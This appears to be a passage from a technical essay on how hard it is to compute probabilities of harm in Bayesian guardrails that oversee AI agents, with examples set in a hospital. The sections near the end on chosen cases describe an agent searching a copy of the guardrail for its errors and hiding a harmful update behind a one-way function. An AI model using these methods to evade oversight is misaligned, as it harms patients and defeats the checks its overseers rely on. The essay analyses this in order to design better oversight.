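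Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* shows that counting a formula's solutions is intractable even for some very simple formulas, including *monotone* ones, which contain no "not". Finding one solution to a monotone formula is easy, because setting every variable to true always works. Similarly, an overseer may easily see that an action could hurt someone but find it intractable to work out how likely that is.

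A guardrail only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold, not compute its exact value. Questions of this kind belong to a class called *PP*. The standard example is deciding whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. Kwisthout reports that deciding whether a posterior probability exceeds a given number is PP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PP.

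PP problems are at least as hard as NP problems. Kwisthout proves this neatly by taking any formula F, adding a new variable y, and asking whether more than half of the settings satisfy "F or y". Half of the settings make y true, and these all satisfy it. There is therefore a majority if and only if at least one setting with y false also satisfies it, which means that F has a solution. For the formula above, 13 of the 16 settings satisfy the new one. If F has 100 variables and a single solution, the satisfying settings exceed half by only one out of 2<sup>101</sup>, and no feasible number of random samples would detect the difference.

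The difficulty in this result comes from risks almost exactly at the threshold, which matter little for guardrails. A hospital with a 5% threshold hardly cares whether the guardrail allows an action with a 5.0000001% risk. If the guardrail may either allow or block actions within a percentage point of the threshold, this proof no longer applies, and the difficulty depends on how hard it is to approximate the probability.

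### Approximation without data

Approximation can be easy with *forward sampling* when the overseer has no data to take into account. Dagum and Horvitz (2013), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, call this method logic sampling. The overseer draws a value for each node that has no parents, then for each node whose parents already have values, until every node has one. It repeats this many times and records how often harm occurs.

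A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that after N samples the recorded fraction is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, we need

$$N = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400.$$

Chavez and Cooper use a cruder inequality, which gives 50,000. Neither figure depends on the number of variables. An error of 0.0001 takes about 184 million samples, which is expensive but still doesn't grow with the network. (Each sample does take longer in a bigger network.)

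Relative approximation is another matter. An estimate within a fixed factor of zero must be zero, and an estimate within a fixed factor of a positive number must be positive. In Cooper's network, such an estimate would be zero exactly when the formula has no solution. Park and Darwiche conclude that relative approximation is NP-hard however generous the factor, so even "within a factor of a million" is too much to ask. (Huggins (2013), in a summary of these results, credits Roth with showing that relative approximation is #P-complete, but Park and Darwiche give that result for exact computation.)

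For a single theory with no data, this shouldn't worry a guardrail's designers much. The hard part is telling a probability of zero from one of 2<sup>−100</sup>, and both are far below any sensible threshold. But tiny probabilities matter when we update on data, because updating can mean dividing one by another.

### Approximation with data

The posterior probability of harm is the probability of the data and harm together, divided by the probability of the data. If these are 3 × 10<sup>−40</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>−40</sup>, the posterior is 75%. Forward sampling would estimate both probabilities as zero.

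Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an accurate approximation for Bayesian networks in general. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarises the result as covering both relative and additive approximation. Guaranteeing any additive error below one half is NP-hard. An error of exactly one half is trivial to guarantee by always returning 0.5.

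To see why, suppose we had a fast estimator whose error was always below one half. We could use it to solve the formula above, one variable at a time.

We tell the estimator that V is true and ask for the probability of a. Given this evidence, the five satisfying settings are equally likely, and a is true in three of them, so the correct answer is 0.6. An estimator with an error of up to 0.49 might return 0.3. We set a variable to true if its estimate is above one half and to false otherwise, so we set a to false. Two solutions remain, one with b true and one with c true. We add "a is false" to the evidence and ask about b. The correct answer is 0.5, and the estimator might return 0.8, so we set b to true. In the one remaining solution c is false, so the correct answer for c is 0. The estimate must then be below one half, and we set c to false. The resulting setting, with only b true, satisfies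 the formula.

The estimates for a and b were very inaccurate, but the method still worked. An estimate can't be above one half if the true probability is 0, or one half or less if the true probability is 1, so we never set a variable to a value that no remaining solution allows. With n variables, we need n questions. If the formula has no solution, the evidence is impossible and the estimator may return nonsense, but we will notice when we check the final setting against the clauses.

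Using a randomised estimator doesn't help much either. Suppose it meets its error bound only with high probability. The method then finds a solution with high probability if there is one, and because of the final check, it never claims a solution that doesn't exist. Problems with fast randomised algorithms that have this one-sided error make up the class *RP*. So a fast randomised estimator would put all of NP inside RP, which complexity theorists think very unlikely.

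We can adapt the argument to produce a hard case for a guardrail. Let harm depend on the toss of one coin, and suppose a certain log entry appears in just two situations:

- The harm coin lands heads, and the other coins satisfy some formula F.
- The harm coin lands tails, and so do all the coins in F and ten spare coins.

The overseer sees the entry. If F has no solution, only the second situation is possible, so the probability of harm is zero. If F has even one solution, the spare coins can land in any of 1,024 ways in the first situation but only one way in the second, so the probability of harm is at least 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold has to tell these cases apart, which means deciding whether F has a solution. Allowing the guardrail to give either answer near the threshold doesn't help, because the probability is never near 5%.

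### Why the usual sampling methods struggle

Rejection sampling, the simulate-and-discard method described earlier, works here in principle. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that the kept samples have exactly the right distribution. But for a formula with 100 variables and one solution, each kept sample takes 2<sup>100</sup> tries on average.

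Unsurprising data can still be improbable. If an overseer reads 1,000 log entries and expected each one with 90% confidence, the probability of the whole log is 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, about 10<sup>−46</sup>. In *Sample-and-Accumulate Algorithms for Belief Updating in Bayes Networks*, Santos, Shimony and Williams (2013) call improbable evidence a serious problem for most sampling algorithms.

One alternative is to keep every sample and weight it by how well it predicts the data. This can waste just as much computation, because a few samples may end up with nearly all the weight. In the 100-variable example, every sample has zero weight until one hits the solution.

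Another approach starts from some setting of the variables and changes them one at a time at random. With suitable rules, the process visits each setting in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. Chavez and Cooper gave a formula for how long the run must be. For a network that manages alarms in an intensive-care unit, it gave about 257 billion steps for each sample. This is a worst-case figure, and the process may get close to the posterior much sooner. But a safety claim that relies on the formula requires running all those steps, and a claim based on a shorter run needs other evidence that the samples are good. In Chavez and Cooper's experiments, the quality of the samples mattered far more than the number.

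*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019) examines several versions of counting and inference with weaker guarantees, which researchers had hoped would be easier. It shows that, in terms of computational complexity, they bring no real gain in efficiency.

### Searching for a theory

Some of the harm bounds need a maximum over theories instead of an average. The closest problem in the literature is finding the *most probable explanation*, the setting of all the unobserved variables that is most probable given the evidence. Each complete setting corresponds to a theory. Its weight is a single product of table entries, which is quick to compute, so the only difficulty is finding the setting with the largest weight among exponentially many. Shimony proved this NP-hard in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994).

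Deciding whether any explanation has a *weight* above some number is NP-complete. Deciding whether any has a *posterior* above some number is harder. Kwisthout reports that it is PP-complete, because the posterior requires dividing by the probability of the evidence. The ranked credible set avoids this division, but the guardrail then has to work down the ranking. Finding the k-th explanation, for arbitrary k, is harder still under the usual assumptions. It is as hard as any problem that a computer could solve in polynomial time with an *oracle* for PP, an imaginary subroutine that answers any PP question in one step.

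The search is quick when one explanation dominates. Kwisthout describes an algorithm that checks whether any explanation has a probability above q, in time proportional to the number of variables multiplied by 2<sup>log q / log(1−q)</sup>. That factor is 2 when q is 0.5, about 4 million when q is 0.1, and about 10<sup>138</sup> when q is 0.01. So the algorithm is good at finding a dominant explanation, but a cautious guardrail also has to find the improbable theories.

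Most theories leave some things open. For example, the theory that a billing program occasionally reads a hospital folder doesn't determine whether it will do so today. Computing such a theory's weight requires summing over everything it leaves open, so the guardrail has to compute a hard sum inside a hard search. Park and Darwiche prove that deciding whether any theory's weight exceeds a given number is complete for *NP<sup>PP</sup>*, the class of problems in NP given an oracle for PP. The independent-data bound leads to the same problem. Computing it requires finding the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, which we can do by adding "harm occurs" to the evidence and searching for the theory with the highest weight.

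The last step of the credible-set bound is a different problem, deciding whether any theory in the set puts the probability of harm above the threshold. In the small formula, let V stand for harm, let a decide between two theories, and leave b and c to chance. If a is true, three of the four settings of b and c cause harm, so that theory puts the probability at 75%. The other theory puts it at 50%. Checking two theories is easy, but with 50 variables to pick the theory and 50 left to chance, there are 2<sup>50</sup> theories, and each one needs a sum over 2<sup>50</sup> cases. Kwisthout also lists this problem as NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete.

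The search is hard even to approximate. Park and Darwiche show that finding the highest weight to within any factor is NP-hard. For the credible-set bound, additive approximation is also hard, even without data. Suppose each setting of the n coins is a separate theory, which predicts certain harm if the setting satisfies a formula and no harm otherwise. The highest predicted probability of harm is then 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't, so any estimate with an error below one half would determine whether a solution exists. Each theory has a prior of 2<sup>−n</sup>, and the bound's guarantee requires a cutoff α below that, so every theory is in the credible set. The average over the same theories would be easy to estimate by forward sampling.

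If the collection contains only a few thousand theories, searching it is feasible, but computing the sum within each theory may still be intractable.

### Theories that are arbitrary programs

Every problem so far has been solvable given enough time, but that changes if the collection includes all computer programs. The standard way to use such a collection is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over all programs, weighted by length as in Bengio's prior.

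No computer can calculate these predictions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof. Suppose a program could calculate them. Then we could write a second program that prints 0 whenever Solomonoff's method gives 1 a probability above one half, and prints 1 otherwise. The method gives each printed bit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2<sup>−t</sup>. But the second program is itself in the collection, with some fixed weight such as 2<sup>−100</sup>, and it predicts its own output perfectly, so the method must also give the first t bits a probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>. With that weight, the two bounds contradict each other once t reaches 101.

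By this argument, any computable substitute must leave out some theories. For every predictor that a computer can run, some program prints a sequence that contradicts its predictions. Realizability is therefore an assumption about the world, and developers can't guarantee it just by saying that they consider every program.

We can still approach Solomonoff's answer gradually by running all the programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total when it prints the observed data. The total rises towards the true probability of the data and never exceeds it. But a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, and that ratio can rise or fall as they grow. Leike and Hutter show that the ratio converges, though nobody can tell when it is close. They also show that no program can in general produce upper or lower limits that converge to the right prediction, and a harm bound needs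 an upper limit.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out another problem with approximations. The prior depends on program length, which varies with the programming language. Defenders reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that they can't rely on both replies, because different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions. An overseer that uses such an approximation could keep giving different verdicts depending on the language its developers picked, even as data accumulate.

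A computable model can have an uncomputable posterior. Ackerman and colleagues construct an example from the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve in general. Their model picks a program at random and prints an endless string of binary digits, running the program one step further for each digit. Each digit is a fair coin toss, except that if the program stops, the digit printed at that step comes from a biased coin. A computer can easily generate such a string. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model picked a particular program, given the string. The denominator of the rule has a term for every program, and the sum depends on which programs ever stop. Ackerman and colleagues show that the denominator can be rescaled so that, in base 5, the digit corresponding to a program is 3 if the program runs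 forever and 2 or 4 if it stops. Anyone who could compute the denominator could therefore solve the halting problem.

This second result is less of a threat to an overseer because it requires an observation with infinitely many exact digits, and real logs are finite. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the posterior is computable when the observations are discrete, or when they include smooth random noise, as most physical measurements do. Computing it may still take exponential time. Their result also requires a model that a computer can sample from, and a computer can't sample from Solomonoff's mixture because some of its programs run forever without printing anything.

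### Which result applies to which computation

In the table, "P ≠ NP" is the usual assumption that some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. This assumption is enough to prove the hardness result in every row that lists it. The counting problems might stay hard even if P = NP.

| Computation | Exact version | Approximation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a theory that settles every variable | Easy | Not needed | None |
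| Probability of harm under one theory, without data | #P-complete | Additive is easy; relative is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Normalising constant | #P-complete | Additive is easy but uninformative for long data; relative is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Average probability of harm, given data | As hard as #P; comparing it with a threshold is PP-complete | Relative is NP-hard, and so is additive with any error below ½ | P ≠ NP, or NP not inside RP for randomised algorithms |
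| Highest weight, if theories settle every variable | NP-hard | NP-hard within any factor | P ≠ NP |
| Whether any such theory's posterior exceeds a cutoff | PP-complete | The PP result covers only the exact cutoff | P ≠ NP |
| Highest weight, or highest product of posterior and harm, if theories leave variables open | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete as a threshold question | NP-hard within any factor | P ≠ NP |
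| Highest probability of harm in the credible set | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete as a threshold question | Relative is NP-hard, and so is additive with any error below ½ | P ≠ NP |
| Solomonoff's prediction over all programs | Uncomputable | Converges, but with no way to know when it is close | None |
| Posterior after an infinitely precise observation | Uncomputable for some models | Computable if the observation is discrete or has smooth noise | None |

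## Judge whether hard cases will arise in use

If the usual complexity assumptions hold, every efficient inference algorithm fails on some instances, but those instances may never arise when a guardrail is used. Defenders of Bayesian oversight can point to encouraging experience elsewhere. Engineers check chip designs by turning them into satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, sometimes millions. Good solvers often finish these in minutes, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Approximate posterior sampling is also used routinely, for instance to reconstruct medical scans from partial measurements.

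The difficulty of an instance depends on where it comes from, and size is a poor guide to it. Chips are made of parts that people had to understand, which gives formulas about them a regularity that solvers exploit. The same solver can fail on a random formula with under a thousand variables, or on one that encodes the breaking of a good cipher. A problem is *typical-case hard* for a given source of instances if every efficient algorithm fails on a sizeable share of the instances from that source.

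Users can also tell when a satisfiability solver fails. Anyone can check a solution it finds, and if it gets stuck, it runs out of time. A posterior sampler that misses the important theories still returns an answer on schedule, and the answer looks like any other. So the daily use of approximate samplers gives less reason than the daily use of solvers to think that hard cases are rare.

### An easy prior with a hard posterior

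*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves a typical-case result about *diffusion models*, the networks behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps. This draws a sample from a prior over pictures. Posterior sampling means drawing a picture that also agrees with a measurement, such as a photograph with a missing region.

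The proof uses a *one-way function* f, which is quick to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reverse on random inputs, except with negligible probability. To sample from the prior, we pick a random string s and output the pair (s, f(s)), which takes one evaluation of f. If we observe only f(s), a posterior sample has to include a string that f maps to the observed value, so drawing one means reversing f.

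The proof also has to show that a network can learn this prior, since otherwise the difficulty might come from learning the prior. Each bit of f(s) is encoded in a number drawn from a bell curve restricted to an evenly spaced grid, and the bit determines whether the grid is shifted by half a step. Under heavy noise the two grids look the same, so there is nothing complicated to learn, while under light noise the network can read s from the rest of the data and compute f(s). A network of moderate size can therefore remove noise accurately at every level, which makes sampling from the prior provably fast, so all the difficulty comes from conditioning on the measurement.

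The result holds even if the sampler is allowed to fail completely on a tenth of the observations and be noticeably wrong a tenth of the time on the rest. Any efficient sampler that met this standard would invert f at least a quarter of the time, which contradicts the definition of f as a one-way function.

Gupta and colleagues get a stronger result if some one-way function takes exponential time to reverse. Posterior sampling with m measurements then takes at least 2<sup>cm</sup> steps for some constant c above zero. Rejection sampling, which simulates samples and discards those that don't fit the measurements, takes about 2<sup>O(m log log d)</sup> steps, where d is the number of dimensions of the data. Even with a million dimensions, log log d is below 5. So on these instances no method is much faster than rejection sampling, including the popular ones that run many candidate samples in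 parallel and copy the promising ones.

A learned world model may therefore generate realistic hospital logs without being able to work out what lies behind a particular log. Developers who read a few generated logs and find them realistic have evidence of a good prior, but not of this second skill. More training on logs may not improve it, because the network in the proof already represents its prior almost perfectly.

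A hospital's computers use functions meant to be one-way in password files and encrypted backups. An exact posterior over theories that include the encryption keys would often reveal what the encrypted files contain, but nobody expects an overseer to decrypt them. In ordinary use, it can treat an encrypted file's contents as unknown and judge the risk by how often such files turn out to be dangerous.

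Gupta and colleagues concede that approximate samplers "seem to do a decent job" in practice and that the prior in their hard case is not very natural. They conclude that any proof that these samplers succeed must assume something about the data.

### Fair coins and a meter

The prior can be much simpler. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) starts from d fair coins, each recorded as +1 or −1. The evidence is a set of weighted sums of these values, with some noise added. For example, we might want to work out which machines in a ward are on from a meter that shows their total power draw.

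Finding which of 200 machines add up to a given total power consumption is a subset sum problem. If we know each machine's consumption to 60 digits, the best known algorithms need about 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Real meters are far less precise. If every machine draws a whole number of watts, a simple table of running totals is enough to solve the problem. Natural data can avoid the worst case in this way.

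In general, multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior of the form

$$P(x \mid y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top} Q x + b^{\top} x\right),$$

where x lists the coins, Q records how strongly each pair tends to agree or disagree, and b depends on the readings. Physicists call this an *Ising model* and use it to study magnets. Any Q can arise from some measurement, because adding a constant to its diagonal changes nothing when every coin's square is 1. So a program that could sample the posterior for every measurement could also sample from every Ising model.

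The difficulty depends on the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q. This gap is wide if the evidence is sharp about some combinations of coins and vague about others. Bruna and Han cite an earlier proof that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can sample from all Ising models with a gap even slightly above 2. Weaker evidence, from the failure of one broad family of algorithms, suggests that sampling becomes hard once the gap exceeds 1. Known algorithms work when the gap is below 1.

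The NP = RP result is about the worst case, since it concerns samplers that must work for every Q. For a Q filled with random numbers, other researchers have shown that samplers whose output changes smoothly with Q fail once the gap exceeds 4. That is closer to a typical-case result, though it leaves out samplers without this smoothness. Bruna and Han also prove that the problem stays hard when narrow bell curves replace the exact values +1 and −1, so the hardness does not depend on the coins being discrete.

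Inference in a learned world model could become hard even if the model's unknowns are simple and independent beforehand, because evidence can make them dependent. For example, if any of fifty faults could have set off an alarm, observing the alarm makes the faults dependent on one another. Whether the resulting posterior is hard to compute depends on the evidence as much as on the model, so developers can't tell by inspecting the model alone.

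### When somebody chooses the cases

A good average record is reassuring if future cases resemble past ones. But a guardrail's cases come from an agent whose training rewarded it for getting things done. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, since such an agent might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates of risk. The argument for worrying goes like this:

1. Developers build an efficient approximation and test it on ordinary proposals. Suppose it badly underestimates the risk of one proposal in a million.
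2. If the agent makes 1,000 ordinary proposals a day, a mistake comes up about once every three years.
3. But the agent chooses what to propose. If the guardrail blocks one version of a plan, the agent can try another, and training rewards whichever versions get through. Its proposals drift towards the guardrail's mistakes, without any intention to deceive.
4. An agent with its own copy of the guardrail can search deliberately. If the copy can judge 10,000 variants a second, the agent should find a mistake in about 100 seconds.
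5. The developers fix that mistake. If the hardness results apply to their collection of theories, every efficient replacement has mistakes of its own.

A person can attack in the same way through anything the overseer reads, such as emails, file names or log entries.

The fourth step matters most in practice, and it doesn't depend on complexity theory, because any approximation with rare errors is vulnerable to a search for those errors. The hardness results matter for the fifth step, because they show that no amount of patching will remove every error.

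### Can the agent find the hard cases?

A defender of Bayesian oversight can reply that the agent has to find the hard cases first, and that a case too hard for the overseer to solve may also be too hard for the agent to construct.

This reply fails for one-way functions. Suppose that each software update at the hospital comes with a secret 256-bit setting s, and the overseer sees only f(s), where f is a one-way function with a different output for every s. The update wipes the allergy records if the first ten bits of s are all 1. If suppliers choose their settings at random, one update in 1,024 is dangerous. Exact inference would reverse f and put the probability of harm for each update at either 0 or 1. An efficient overseer can't do that, and if f hides those ten bits well, the overseer can't do noticeably better than answering 0.1% every time.

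For random updates, 0.1% is the right frequency, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows them all. An agent that is trying to wipe the records just picks an s that starts with ten 1s and computes f(s), which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The guardrail allows this update too. The agent never had to solve a hard problem, because it started from the answer. (The example is contrived, but a program that arrives in an encrypted archive raises the same difficulty.)

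There is also a general argument that a solver's failures are easy to find. Suppose an efficient program that searches for solutions to formulas misses a solution for some formula of length n. We can write the statement "there is a formula of length n that has a solution, but the program misses it" as a new formula, because checking it only involves running the program, and then give this formula to the program. If the program solves it, the solution contains a formula on which the program fails. If the program doesn't solve it, the new formula is itself a failure, since it has a solution. An attacker who has the program's code therefore needs little more computing power than the program itself to find a failure.

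For a large neural network, though, a formula describing one run would have billions of variables, so this argument is more a concern in principle than a practical attack. The defender's reply is somewhat convincing when the agent has no copy of the guardrail, gets few attempts, and can act only through commands too limited to implement a one-way function. It is much less convincing when the agent can write and run its own code, which could include such a function.

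One defence for the overseer is to include the theory that the agent chose s in order to do harm. Suppose this theory has a prior of 1%. Exact inference would use f(s) to confirm or refute it, but the efficient overseer learns nothing from f(s) and leaves it at 1%. The average probability of harm is then about 1.1%, so a guardrail that uses this average still allows the update. A credible-set guardrail with a cutoff of 0.0005 has to include this theory, which predicts certain harm, so it blocks the update along with those of every honest supplier.

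A less demanding defence is to require the agent to reveal s. The overseer can then compute f(s) and check the ten bits. This works if the overseer knows there is a secret to ask for, but an agent that writes its own software might hide the dangerous condition where nothing identifies it.

### Which assumptions still stand

All these arguments rest on unproved assumptions, and several assumptions of this kind were disproved in autumn 2026. In the table, 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The exponential time hypothesis was the assumption that solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some constant c above zero.

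| Assumption | Standing in early December 2026 | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Unproved, widely believed | Worst-case hardness of exact inference, approximation and search |
| NP is not inside RP | Unproved, widely believed | The same for randomised algorithms, and the Ising result |
| One-way functions exist | Unproved, widely believed | The diffusion result and the hidden-setting attack |
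| Some one-way function takes exponential time to reverse | Unproved, and now false for some simple kinds of function | The near-optimality of rejection sampling |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Refuted in October | None of the results above |
| No substantially faster algorithms for 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths | Refuted in October | None of the results above |

The last row matters least here. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) wrote up and strengthened a proof by an Anthropic model. The result lowers the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. Both problems already had polynomial algorithms, so they were never evidence that inference is intractable. The saving is also small. It is less than 2% of the steps for 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers, even ignoring the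 new algorithm's overheads.

The exponential time hypothesis is more relevant to inference, because Cooper's reduction is from 3SAT. OpenAI released a refutation of it in late October, followed by Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both have computer-checked proofs, and both algorithms also count solutions, so they speed up the exact calculation of some probabilities. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

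The speed-up is very small for any formula that a computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

$$2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

If logarithms are base 2 and the constant hidden in the O is one, then at n = 65,536, log n is 16, and log log n and √(log n) are both 4. These cancel, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying all 2<sup>n</sup> settings. The exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup> variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables.

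Even an algorithm that substantially reduced the exponent could be too slow to use. If an overseer had 2<sup>200</sup> cases to consider, cutting the exponent by a tenth would leave 2<sup>180</sup>, which would take about 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> years at a billion cases a second. A method that took 2<sup>√n</sup> steps for n variables would be a major theoretical advance, but it would still need 2<sup>100</sup> steps for 10,000 variables.

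Fortnow adds that the new algorithm doesn't help with subset sum, because translating that problem into 3SAT creates too many extra variables. He also says that results proved from the exponential time hypothesis may still be true, though they have lost their proofs. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement for the hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps. Large hard instances would still be infeasible to solve if that were true.

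These refutations should somewhat reduce confidence in hardness assumptions. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove several of these assumptions in the near future. One was a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis, and both forms were refuted ten years later. The main evidence for the stronger form had been that many capable people had failed to find a faster algorithm, and this kind of evidence is now less convincing.

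There is more evidence for P ≠ NP. Gasarch finds it persuasive that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, whereas only about 15 to 20 problems have fast algorithms if and only if 3SUM does. Fortnow (2026) concluded in *Open No More* that none of the hundreds of other results OpenAI released in early October brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

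Assuming that one-way functions exist is riskier than assuming P ≠ NP. Their existence implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse, so they might not exist even if P ≠ NP. Cryptography also relies on particular candidates, and benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that someone could find a fast algorithm for inverting one of these at any time.

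Something like this has now happened. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected. In November, Anthropic had also published a quantum algorithm that makes certain problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) easier to solve. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat from that result but warns against dismissing it.

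Neither announcement shows that one-way functions don't exist. The diffusion result requires only one function that is hard to reverse, and that function doesn't need the algebraic structure that makes a function useful for key exchange or digital signatures. An attacker who wants to hide a setting from an overseer can likewise choose any function that is hard to reverse, with or without that structure.

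The new satisfiability algorithms weaken the claim that rejection sampling is nearly optimal. If each output bit of f depends on at most k input bits, for some fixed k, then reversing f is a satisfiability problem with at most k variables per clause, and OpenAI's algorithm solves it in less than exponential time. Gupta and colleagues had noted that many candidate one-way functions have this form, which would extend their results to shallow networks. For such functions, the exponential version of the result no longer holds, but the basic version still does because the new running time grows faster than any polynomial.

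## Test a claim that structure makes inference tractable

The hardness results cover families of theories broad enough to express awkward formulas or one-way functions. A developer can reply that the overseer's theories belong to a narrower family that some efficient algorithm handles. That may well be true, and one can often check it. But a narrower family leaves out theories, and the harm bound holds only if the true theory remains in the family. So the hospital itself, as well as the world model, must have the structure that makes inference tractable.

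### Low treewidth

The standard way to do exact inference is *variable elimination*, which removes the variables from a network one at a time. Suppose an old server at the hospital may have failed, which may have corrupted a backup, which may have lost a patient's allergy record. The server failed with probability 10%. The backup is corrupt with probability 50% if the server failed and 10% if it didn't. A corrupt backup has lost the record with probability 50%, and a sound one never has. A lost record harms the patient with probability 20%, and nothing else harms the patient.

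We first eliminate the server by adding the probabilities of the two ways the backup could be corrupt: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. The remaining steps don't involve the server. Eliminating the backup gives a probability of 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07 that the record is lost, and eliminating the record gives a probability of 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014 for harm. In a chain of 1,000 such variables, listing every combination would take about 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, while elimination takes a few thousand.

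In a more tangled network, we eliminate a variable by multiplying together all the tables that mention it and then summing over its values. This leaves a new table covering every other variable that appeared in those tables. The order of elimination can greatly affect how large the new tables are. If 20 programs all depend on one server, eliminating the programs first produces only tables with two rows. Eliminating the server first produces a table over all 20 programs, with about a million rows.

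*Treewidth* is the number of variables in the largest new table when we use the order that makes this number smallest. The chain and the server with its programs both have treewidth 1. For n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, elimination takes roughly n × 2<sup>w+1</sup> steps.

| Treewidth | Steps for 1,000 variables | Time at a billion steps a second | Memory for the largest new table |
|---|---|---|---|
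| 10 | 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 2 milliseconds | 8 kilobytes |
| 30 | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 36 minutes | 9 gigabytes |
| 60 | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 73,000 years | 9 million terabytes |

The memory requirement may be as hard to avoid as the time requirement. Results in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggest that, if a recent conjecture holds, every deterministic inference algorithm needs memory exponential in the treewidth.

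Could a cleverer algorithm ignore treewidth? Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, proved in 2010 that it could not, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Let s be the size of the network in bits. Their theorem excludes any algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks and runs in time

$$f(G)\cdot s^{\,o(w/\log w)},$$

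where G is the network's graph with all the parents of each variable joined to one another, and f is any computable function. It applies even if the algorithm has no evidence to deal with and only has to decide whether a probability is above zero.

Inference can still be easy in some networks of high treewidth. Suppose the unknowns are n fair coins, and each log entry records whether the number of heads among some three of them is odd or even. The treewidth can be very large, but Gaussian elimination finds every coin's posterior probability in about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Kwisthout and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm might exploit a special property like this.

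As the previous section recounted, OpenAI and Anthropic released computer-checked refutations of the exponential time hypothesis in autumn 2026, so the theorem no longer rules out such algorithms. P ≠ NP still implies that some networks of high treewidth are hard, because it implies that some networks are hard, and those of low treewidth are all easy. But P ≠ NP alone doesn't imply that inference time must grow almost exponentially with treewidth.

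One can check a particular world model by trying some elimination orders and recording the largest table each would create, without filling in any numbers. An order that creates only small tables proves that the treewidth is low. A simple rule, such as always eliminating the variable with the fewest neighbours, often finds a good one. Becker and Geiger (2001) give an algorithm with a guarantee: if the best order requires handling at most k variables at once, the order it finds requires at most 3.67k. But its running time contains a factor of 2<sup>4.67k</sup>, which is about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> for a treewidth of only 10 (k = 11), so its value is more theoretical than practical.

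Limiting the number of parents per variable does not guarantee low treewidth, although according to Kwisthout and colleagues, engineers commonly try to keep treewidth low this way. For example, a model might track infections in a row of 60 hospital beds over 60 days, where each patient's infection depends on that patient's state the day before and on one neighbour's. No variable in this model has more than two parents, but the treewidth is about 60.

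Learning makes inference harder. Suppose a theory consists of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about how a hospital works, and each log entry depends on only two of them. Once the log has an entry for each of the 4,950 pairs, every question shares a table with every other. Eliminating the first question then leaves a table over the remaining 99, so inference again takes about 2<sup>100</sup> operations. The same happens in a model of people who all influence one another. I therefore don't expect a general model of people and institutions to have low treewidth, although a model of one infusion pump might.

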